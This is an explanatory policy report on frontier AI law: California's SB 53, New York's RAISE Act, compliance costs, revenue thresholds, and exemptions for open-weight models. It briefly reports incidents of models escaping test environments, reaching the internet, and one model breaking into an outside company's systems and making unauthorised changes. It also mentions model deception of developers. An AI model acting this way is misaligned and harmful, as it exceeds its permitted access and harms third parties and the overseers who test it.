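The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the study by Bommasani and colleagues, so this is a defence by people who proposed the approach. They do not claim that the present law is enough. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues say the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

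California might never receive a report of a serious near miss because of how SB 53 defines an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An escape that hurt nobody would count only if the model had deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The federal draft would not require actual harm, but it leaves out deception by the model.

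California is already considering stronger powers. A report the Governor released in November recommends authority to order emergency shutdowns, as well as the baseline standards and independent testing described earlier. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations, according to Hashim and colleagues. This fits the argument that disclosure can be a first step, but SB 53's reports may not have led to the proposals, which came before the state's first public summary of incidents was due.

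That summary will combine incidents and remove the companies' names. To help legislators write fairer rules for open and closed models, it would also have to show how the developer released each model and whether its safeguards were active. There are so few frontier developers that even those two facts might identify the company.

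## What does compliance cost, and do company-size limits protect new entrants?

Published estimates of what a frontier AI rule costs a developer range from about 280 hours of paperwork a year to roughly €1.4 million per model. All of these figures are forecasts, and several concern drafts that later changed. Nobody appears to have published what developers have spent under SB 53 or the EU Code of Practice. The annual audit in Illinois has no published price.

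Much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small developers, so American legislators have reserved the heaviest duties for companies above a size limit. This spares small companies those duties, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.

### The Future Society's estimate

The most detailed figures come from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for large models. The analysis estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation. It assumed that evaluating a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would take five extra staff three months, at San Francisco salaries, and that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the work by a third. It also assumed that outside experts would charge $3,000 a day, and that the chance of failing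 the first outside evaluation and paying for another would rise from 10 percent for the smallest model to 90 percent for the largest.

| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | about €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
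| Total | about €0.8 million | about €1.0 million | about €1.4 million |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

A hundredfold increase in training compute thus raises the cost of compliance by only about 70 percent.

The percentages in the last row are low because The Future Society counted the full price of buying the chips as investment. For GPT-4, that meant about 25,000 chips and a total investment of €457 million. A start-up could rent chips instead. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and compliance would add almost 8 percent. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, and compliance would add $0.9 million, or nearly two-thirds. The true shares are lower, because a developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. Still, a fixed compliance cost is proportionally largest for developers with cheap training recipes, if the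 rule covers them at all.

The Future Society also counted only the work that the draft would add to what developers already did. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes how a similar choice caused a dispute over the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including the cost would be "misleading". Both could be right about different companies, because an incumbent pays only for the extra work, while a newcomer may have to set up the whole system.

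### American and other estimates

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security produced an official figure in September 2024, when it proposed quarterly reports on the largest models and computing clusters. Developers would have reported their training plans, security measures and test results (Federal Register, 2024). A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it submitted seven reports with no changes.

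The bureau expected the work to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates this as 333 hours per company. According to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, the bureau described all the companies as well-resourced. President Trump has since rescinded the executive order behind the proposal.

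Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, said the estimate was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year, but her company does not develop frontier models. Official estimates of this kind can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

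Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the hours of work needed to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These are guesses by language models about a version of the bill that still required regular outside audits. CSIS reports that the requirement for outside evaluation met fierce opposition and was dropped from the signed text. A similar requirement was added to SB 53 and then removed in 2025.

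*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the EU Code of Practice gives no figure for compliance costs. The article cites an estimate by Germany's statistical office of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, but that estimate is for high-risk AI systems, which come under a different part of the Act.

Estimates in hours leave out the cost of computing and outside services. One set of cyber tests could use between $4,400 and $89,000 worth of tokens, and simulating a well-funded attacker on an open-weight model could cost about a million dollars. If a rule required such a simulation, an open-weight developer could pay roughly twice as much as an API provider with a similar model.

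Small companies may also pay more for each hour of compliance work. California's impact assessment for new privacy rules assumed that in-house staff would do a risk assessment at $56.40 an hour. Rinehart objects that many small businesses would have to hire consultants, and he found a market rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity specialists.

### The same cost for three companies

The following table applies three of the estimates to a hypothetical entrant with $50 million in annual revenue, a challenger with $500 million and an incumbent with $10 billion. It values the American compliance hours at $100.61 each, the lawyers' hourly wage in California's privacy assessment, and converts The Future Society's euro figures at that organization's own rate of about $1.08 per euro.

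| Estimate | Cost | Entrant | Challenger | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting proposal, one year | $33,500 | 0.07% | 0.007% | 0.0003% |
| Early RAISE bill, first year | $108,000–$283,000 | 0.2–0.6% | 0.02–0.06% | 0.001–0.003% |
| EU draft, one model | $0.9–1.5 million | 1.8–3.1% | 0.18–0.31% | 0.009–0.015% |

The entrant's share is always 200 times the incumbent's. An incumbent probably releases more models, but even with five a year under the EU draft, compliance would cost it less than 0.1 percent of revenue.

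Compliance costs of 3 percent of revenue would probably not keep an entrant out of the market. At the rental price above, training a model with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million in computing, nearly three times the entrant's annual revenue. Investors who had paid for that would be unlikely to give up over another $1.5 million. The demand on staff could be a bigger problem. At a company of 40, the five people in The Future Society's estimate would be an eighth of the workforce, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would keep them busy for more than five months.

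These estimates suggest that current duties are a minor burden for an entrant with a large training budget and a more serious one for an entrant that trains cheaply. They do not measure delay, legal risk or lost customers. For example, after the GDPR took effect, websites were more likely to keep their largest vendors, so a small supplier can lose business for reasons largely unrelated to its own compliance costs.

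### Revenue and spending tests

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would spare the entrant most of this work, because their heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes those duties as SB 53's most significant. Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's top tier has no revenue threshold, so an entrant exempt from California's heavier duties still has the full set of EU duties if it offers a model above 10^25 FLOP in the EU.

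The states' $500 million limit counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates as well as its own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share its controlling owner. A start-up can therefore accept a large company's investment without having that company's revenue counted, if the investor doesn't gain control. If the large company buys the start-up, their combined revenue counts.

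The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also charges large developers for the office that administers it. They pay in "pro rata shares", but that clause does not specify how the shares are calculated. A company with $600 million in revenue would pay as much as one with $60 billion if the shares were equal, but a hundredth as much if they were proportional to revenue.

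The RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models (DLA Piper, 2025). Under that test, a well-funded laboratory had the full duties even if it had never sold anything. The switch to a revenue test removed those duties for such a laboratory.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines the two approaches. It would cover only developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. A start-up below both financial thresholds would have no duties under the framework, however much compute it used. This partly answers David Sacks's objection that a 10^25 threshold would eventually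 cover much of Silicon Valley.

Five invented companies show how the tests differ. The last column uses research spending alone, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed.

| Company | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Anthropic's test | $1 billion research test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: $50 million revenue, $300 million research, model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory: no revenue, $1.5 billion research, model at 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Covered | Covered |
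| Incumbent with efficient training: $5 billion AI revenue, $3 billion research, model at 6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Retailer: $100 billion revenue, none from AI, $400 million AI research, model at 2 × 10^26 | Full duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Open-weight developer: $20 million revenue, $200 million research, highly capable model at 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

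### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Ball co-wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment before joining the White House's science and technology office.

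Part of their argument is that rules aimed at leading companies would go out of date more slowly, because the list of those companies changes less quickly than the way they train models. Legislators can also follow that list more easily. A compute threshold also raises questions that a spending test avoids. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count? Does a model that keeps learning after release ever finish training? If a covered model discovers a far more efficient design, should the law also cover a new model that uses the design but took little compute to train?

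They also point out that some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. A developer might fail to guard a research secret that would let a foreign government build powerful models, or hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. A law that covered the company could deal with all of these. It could also require regular reports, so officials would not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

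They argue that using dangerous capabilities as the trigger would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. A spending threshold removes that incentive, because a company that crosses it is covered whatever its tests find. The threshold also exempts start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on a handful of companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance and medicines. Regulators supervise banks because a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. For medicines, they approve the product itself, since a drug company usually cannot make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. On this comparison, a hosted model resembles the financial product because its safety depends on what the provider does every day. Published weights are more like the pill, since the developer's later conduct has little effect on copies others hold.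 Company-based regulation therefore suits API providers better than open-weight developers, except for the work the latter do before release.

### Evasion and the effect on growth

A company could try to avoid a spending test by splitting its research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. SB 53 and the RAISE Act similarly count affiliates' revenue.

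Disputes over what counts as spending are harder to settle. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a threshold if allowed to leave out abandoned experiments and repeated computation. It also recommends excluding openly available resources. A company that builds on someone else's published weights would then not have to count the cost of producing those weights, so a spending test would favour it over a rival that pretrains its own model.

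A sharp revenue threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose a developer expects to finish the year with $499 million in revenue when a customer offers it a $2 million contract. If it signs before the end of December, it becomes a large developer on 1 January. By The Future Society's range, the extra duties might cost $0.9 million to $1.5 million per model, or 45 to 75 percent of the contract's value. The developer would also face penalties that do not apply below the threshold. It might well ask the customer to delay signing until January.

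This would mostly affect the timing of sales. A company growing by 20 percent a year would give up about $100 million in new revenue by staying below the threshold, to avoid a compliance cost of perhaps 0.3 percent of its current revenue. Heavier duties, such as an annual audit, would strengthen the incentive to stay below it. Legislators could weaken that incentive by averaging revenue over several years or introducing the duties in stages.

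If a laboratory has no customers, its spending is a better guide than its revenue to whether it can afford to comply. If it spends $1 billion a year on research, a $1.5 million compliance bill is 0.15 percent of that amount. It may also use powerful models internally before it sells anything.

### Low revenue and high capability

A revenue test also affects API providers and open-weight developers differently. An API provider charges for use, so its revenue tends to grow as more people use its model. When people use an open-weight model, much of the income can go to the companies that host it. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $100 million a year, while hosting companies earn $2 billion from running the model. The developer has only the basic duties in California and New York, and the hosts have none. An API provider that earned all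 $2.1 billion itself would have the full duties.

That difference is the reverse of the difference in risk, because only the open-weight developer is unable to withdraw its model. The advantage mainly benefits independent developers. Meta and Alibaba also publish weights, but their other businesses put them far above the $500 million limit.

In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues advised California against generic company-size thresholds because small organisations can build influential and risky models, and gave DeepSeek as their example. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also relatively small by conventional measures such as the number of employees. The same measures could also cover a very large company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI, like the retailer in the table.

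If a threshold should follow from the rule's purpose, as they argue, a limit based on revenue or staff suits a rule meant to encourage start-ups, while one based on capabilities shown in tests suits a rule meant to prevent misuse. A limit based on the number of users suits rules about widespread disruption, but open-weight developers often do not know how many users they have. SB 53 aims both to reduce catastrophic risk and to avoid burdening small companies, but its revenue threshold only helps avoid the burden.

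Revenue is at least a practical measure, because companies already track it and can see when they are nearing the limit. Outsiders can look up a listed company's revenue, but many AI developers are private. Research spending is harder to check, since the company decides which engineers and chips to count as AI research. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether they were covered, and many concluded that they were not.

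Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-based law could miss dangerous models from behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They recommend stronger defences for critical infrastructure and tentatively suggest that a law might also cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities. Anthropic likewise says that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Such a rule could cover the small open-weight developer in the table, but only after someone had tested its model. If the developer had to pay $1 million to simulate an attacker, the test would take 5 percent of its annual revenue. A public testing body would therefore have to pay much of the cost for the size limit to keep protecting the developer.

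## What happens when open-weight models are exempted?

Some rules exempt open-weight models regardless of their capabilities or their developer's size. This gives open-weight developers an advantage over API providers, even though only API providers can withdraw a model after release. The clearest recent example is the testing framework the White House completed in August 2026.

### What is known about the White House framework

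The executive order of 2 June does not mention open weights. The framework it requested would let a developer find out whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and help choose the "trusted partners" that would receive the model after the government did. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through it with leading AI companies the next day but did not publish it.

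Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous people familiar with those discussions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. The framework excludes open models, and one clause rules out reading it as restricting them after release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal article, specifies that the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and hacking and that the exemption is for open models made by US companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, heard about the same exemption from three people. The reports may share some sources, so their agreement is weaker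 evidence than it looks.

The exemption may not have lasted. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report on 13 August that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capability. The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether officials had made the change. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act.

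Review could seriously inconvenience a closed developer. For up to 30 days, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access, according to Axios. A company with a six-month lead could lose a sixth of that lead. Participation is voluntary, but industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later.

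### The two versions of Muse Spark

Meta's Muse Spark shows how the exemption could treat closely related models differently. Meta began selling API access to version 1.1 on 9 July 2026. On 5 August it disclosed that the model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the model's internet access to a configuration mistake by Irregular, the testing company. The model then found a weakness in an outside service and made unauthorised changes there. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

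At the time, Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this plan was no reason to test it less rigorously. In October, Meta released the weights of a later version as Muse Spark Open.

Suppose both versions had the same hacking ability, high enough for review. Under the framework as reported in early August, Meta would have been expected to submit the hosted version but not the downloadable one. In practice, the hosted version might not have qualified either, because Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's models might fall outside the review even when closed.

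The incident happened before anyone could have downloaded the weights, so the form of release had nothing to do with it. A model that attacks outside systems during testing is equally dangerous whether its developer later sells access or publishes the weights. Review before release is more valuable for the open version, which Meta cannot withdraw later, yet the reported framework exempts it.

A model can also change from closed to open-weight. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for several days before it published the weights. If an American company did the same, officials would have to decide whether the model counted as closed on its first day. If they looked only at the developer's plans, a company could avoid review by promising to publish the weights and then changing its mind.

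### Does the exemption help open developers?

An open-weight developer trying to catch up avoids a delay its larger rivals may face. It also keeps control of its release date, which matters if customers are waiting or a competitor is about to publish something similar.

But an exempt developer could also lose customers. Nolan reports a concern that buyers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and that companies working with open weights do not know whether they could voluntarily submit a model for review. PYMNTS notes that banks, payment firms and merchants like open models because they can run them privately, but must also consider security when they choose a supplier. If a bank's risk department treats government review as a mark of quality, an exempt developer has no way to earn that mark.

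The White House order could strengthen this effect. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If only closed models can be covered, this provision would send customers to closed developers, although the department could still offer open models as ordinary security tools.

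Nobody has published evidence that either effect has changed sales. Letting open-weight developers volunteer for review would keep most of the advantage and remove much of the disadvantage.

The framework's secrecy makes the uncertainty worse. More than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the August briefings, so a start-up could be exempt without knowing the terms.

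The framework relies on American developers' voluntary cooperation, so it wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models even without the exemption. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the policy consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The exemption may still be partly a response to those models. Tech Brew suggests that the administration wants more American models after the controversy over Chinese ones.

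### Exemptions in Europe and in export rules

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from its two documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish information about its design and use as well as its weights. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy.

The exemption also depends on how the developer makes money. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act disqualifies monetised open-source products. Under the Act's recitals, monetisation includes charging for the model itself, for technical support or for other services related to the model. This favours a company that can give its model away because it earns money elsewhere, such as from advertising or shopping. An independent developer that relies on support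 contracts may lose the exemption even if it releases the same weights under the same licence.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption altogether. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the Act's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is below it and could qualify if its licence met the conditions and the AI Office did not designate it as having systemic risk. The EU thus exempts weaker open models but not those near the frontier, where the White House exemption, as first reported, would have mattered most. Because the cut-off is normally based on compute, open developers who train efficiently can keep the exemption for longer.

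Export rules have generally been looser for public technology, partly because a licence requirement can do little about a file that anyone can already download. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, however capable the model. The bureau judged that the benefits of letting companies publish weights outweighed the risks at that time.

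The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open model, as the security duty in the EU's Code of Practice does. The rule was never tested in practice, because in May 2025 the bureau announced that it would rescind it and told staff not to enforce it.

Export controls put hosted models at a disadvantage in 2026. The June directive blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models by requiring an export licence. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. US export law generally does not cover technology that is already public. A developer could therefore need a licence to give foreigners filtered, monitored access to a model, but would not need one if the model's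 weights were already public.

China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 treat hosted access differently. They list 23 AI technologies and would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The licensing provision suggests that a company might need some form of approval before first publishing a model that uses a listed technology. If so, China could review a new open-weight model before release, which the American rule of 2025 did not provide for.

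| Rule | What is exempt | Limits of the exemption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House testing framework | Open-weight models from US companies | Officials reportedly planned to include models at the frontier | Completed August 2026, unpublished |
| EU AI Act | Open-source models, from two documentation duties | Free licence, no monetisation, no systemic risk | In force |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Published weights, and closed models weaker than the best open one | No capability limit on published weights | Never enforced; rescission announced May 2025 |
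| China's draft export controls | Technology that is already public | Open-source exports would get simplified licensing | Draft, October 2026 |

### When does a definition of "open" change what companies release?

Qiu and colleagues study this question with a model of two companies. A "generalist" owns a general-purpose AI model and chooses how openly to release it, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use), where a hosted model is close to 0. A "specialist" then adapts the model to a particular field, which is easier if the model is more open. Before either company acts, the regulator sets how open a model must be to count as open and a penalty for models below that line. The penalty can represent the cost of any duty from which open models are exempt.

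The generalist's profit is

U = (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

Here ω is openness, α₀ is the model's performance at the start, and α₁ is its performance after the specialist has improved it, which also equals the revenue it earns. The generalist's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, and ε is the smaller benefit, such as a better reputation, that it gets from an open one. The second term is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, and the third, with hosting cost c, is the cost of running it for customers. The penalty p applies only if ω is below the regulator's line. The specialist improves the model until further work would cost more than it earns, which gives

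α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

Suppose a closed model would bring in $100 million, shared equally. Let one unit be $1 billion, so α₀ is 0.1, and set δ at 0.5, ε at 0.1 and c at 0.05.

| Openness | Total revenue | Generalist's profit before any penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (closed) | $100 million | $45 million |
| 0.5 | $281 million | $27 million |
| 0.7 | $385 million | $9 million |
| 0.8 | $444 million | –$5 million |

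Without regulation, the generalist keeps its model closed. If the regulator sets the openness threshold for exemption at 0.5 and the penalty at $20 million, the generalist would make $25 million by staying closed and $27 million by opening its model just enough to qualify. It therefore opens the model, and the specialist's profit rises from $50 million to about $138 million.

If the regulator tightens the definition of "open" by moving the threshold to 0.7 and keeps the same penalty, the generalist does better to keep its model closed and pay it. The stricter definition therefore makes the model less open. With a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty of $50 million, the generalist would lose money whether it met the threshold or paid the penalty, so it does not release the model.

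Qiu and colleagues go beyond this example by letting the two companies bargain over how to share the revenue. They find that a well-chosen rule can make both companies better off when the original model is weak, because the specialist adds a lot of value. When the model is already strong, the rule can at most move money from the generalist to the specialist. The owner of a strong model also gives up more by opening it, so it takes a larger penalty to change its decision. This fits how companies behave. Google, for example, publishes less capable models and keeps its best ones closed.

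By this reasoning, the White House exemption would rarely persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to publish a leading model, because a month's delay is a small loss compared with giving up the revenue from hosting it. The exemption mainly rewards companies that would have published anyway, though it might change the decision for a company like Meta, which publishes some models and keeps others closed. Europe's exemption is probably an even weaker incentive. The Future Society estimated that documentation and quality management would cost €360,000 per model under an earlier draft, and a company that wants to avoid this cost must give up any income from the model. Open models above 10^25 FLOP normally lose the exemption, so it gives companies no reason to publish them.

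The economic model leaves out competition between several generalists. It also assumes that more openness and better performance are generally good, although Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator must also consider safety risks. The model can help predict whether an exemption will lead a company to publish its weights, but it can't establish whether the company should publish them.

### Is there any point in testing open weights?

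MacCarthy believes the exemption came partly from a campaign by the newly formed Little Tech Association and Nvidia, which makes AI chips and is a leading American developer of open-weight models. The campaign was a response to hints from some officials that they might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from Nvidia that Microsoft (2026) also published, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposes a ban. It argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that weaknesses are found sooner when many teams can look for them. It also argues that closed models are not inherently safe, since criminals can break into them or misuse them.

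These are good reasons not to ban open models in general, but much weaker reasons to skip a test. A test would delay a release by a month at most, and defenders would still get the same model afterwards. MacCarthy accepts that a ban on open models would be "a terrible idea" but says the campaign went too far if it led to an exemption from safety review. He considers publishing weights a business choice that should not change a company's duty to reduce foreseeable risks.

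The usual objection is that safety tests of open models are pointless because users can strip out the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but a provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training data and close a customer's account, while the developer of a downloaded model can do neither.

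A better answer to the objection is that a test need not measure safeguards at all. The June order calls for a benchmark of cyber capabilities, and it is useful to know whether a model can break into a network even if it would normally refuse. Testers can remove the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, had already recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 also show that such testing is possible when the developer cooperates, even a Chinese developer.

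The government's options after a bad result are less clear. The June order does not authorise it to block a release. It could warn the developer, which might then keep the weights private, or it could use the 30 days to help software companies and infrastructure operators fix the weaknesses the model can find. That head start matters more for an open model because nobody can restrict access once the weights are public.

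MacCarthy wants to go further and ban models that fail. Critics reply that people abroad would download the weights anyway and that only law-abiding Americans would lose access. He compares this to the argument that gun bans disarm only the innocent, but a gun is much harder to copy than a file. His comparisons to copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material are closer, because both involve files that anyone can duplicate. The law has not eliminated either, but it gives mainstream services a strong reason to remove them. A ban could similarly make Hugging Face and the large cloud companies drop a dangerous model. That would stop most businesses and casual users from using it, but a skilled attacker with a copy and rented chips would be much harder to stop.

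MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies and servers are the main gap, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argues that the United States would have more influence in talks with China if every model, open or closed, had to meet American safety rules before entering the American market. Exempting open models gives Chinese developers the market access they want without requiring them to meet those rules.

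### Openness in return for antitrust protection

Leading AI laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which would let them cooperate on security without legal penalties. In October 2026, *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a paper from the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, proposed granting companies this protection in return for a promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

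Its argument is mainly commercial. Developers around the world often start with Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek because American companies release open models too irregularly to plan around. Once weights are public, many hosting companies can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The laboratories hold back even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The safe harbour would let them work together against distillation.

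The proposal would help hosting companies and businesses that adapt models. It could hurt independent open-weight developers, which would have to compete with free models that much richer companies keep releasing. Incumbents would also get legal permission to cooperate, and the limits of that permission would matter as much as the releases.

The plan is stricter on safety than the White House exemption because a model would have to pass an evaluation before its release. But a laboratory that preferred to keep its models closed would have little reason to help them pass, since it could claim the antitrust protection, fail the evaluation and publish nothing. Congress could prevent this by making the protection lapse if a company missed several scheduled releases, though that would pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model. A company could instead meet the schedule with an older or less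 capable model that was safe to publish, if Congress defined "capable" loosely enough.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, suggests releasing models more slowly. According to SmarterX, its plan starts with monitored API access and widens access only as the evidence supports each step, up to a full release of the weights. The White House exemption spares open-weight developers the cost of hosting and monitoring a model in those early stages, but it also removes the period in which someone could discover a danger and stop the release.

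## Who writes the standards, and is the advantage deliberate?

Legislators borrowed much of the content of today's frontier AI standards from safety policies already written by companies that mainly sell access to hosted models. Those companies therefore have a head start on compliance. Neither fact proves that they wanted the rules in order to hold back competitors, and some of their own proposals could hurt them.

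### From company policy to legal duty

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within the next nine months. California, New York and Illinois later required large developers to have a framework, so an incumbent could often comply by revising a document it already had. A newcomer can copy the structure of a published framework, but it is at a disadvantage because it lacks the staff and testing systems to carry one out. ARI (2026) proposes holding every framework to minimum federal standards, so companies would decide less of the content themselves.

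The largest developers also have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In November 2024 it issued a guide to the components of a safety framework. Of those six companies, only Meta was then publishing the weights of its best models. Three important open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, were not members.

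The European Commission involved more people in the Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, led the drafting, and the Commission says more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including companies, researchers, copyright holders and civil society groups. Model providers also had their own workshops with the experts. Small developers could comment too, but a company with a policy department could much more easily follow four working groups through three drafts.

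Other committees write formal technical standards. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI, and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. JTC 21 mostly writes standards for high-risk uses such as hiring, so it has affected frontier models less than the Code has. National standards bodies vote in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but company employees can serve as their experts. Google can afford to send an engineer to years of meetings much more easily than a start-up can.

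### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) calls for a federal law based on the California, New York and Illinois measures. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks. Large developers would publish frameworks and reports, protect unreleased weights, report incidents and hire an independent auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would test the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

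One provision would favour hosted models. It would bar federal agencies from using a frontier system without a recognised safety evaluation of the system as deployed, including its safeguards. The evaluation of a hosted model would count its filters. An agency that ran an open-weight model on its own servers could add filters too, but that installation would need its own evaluation.

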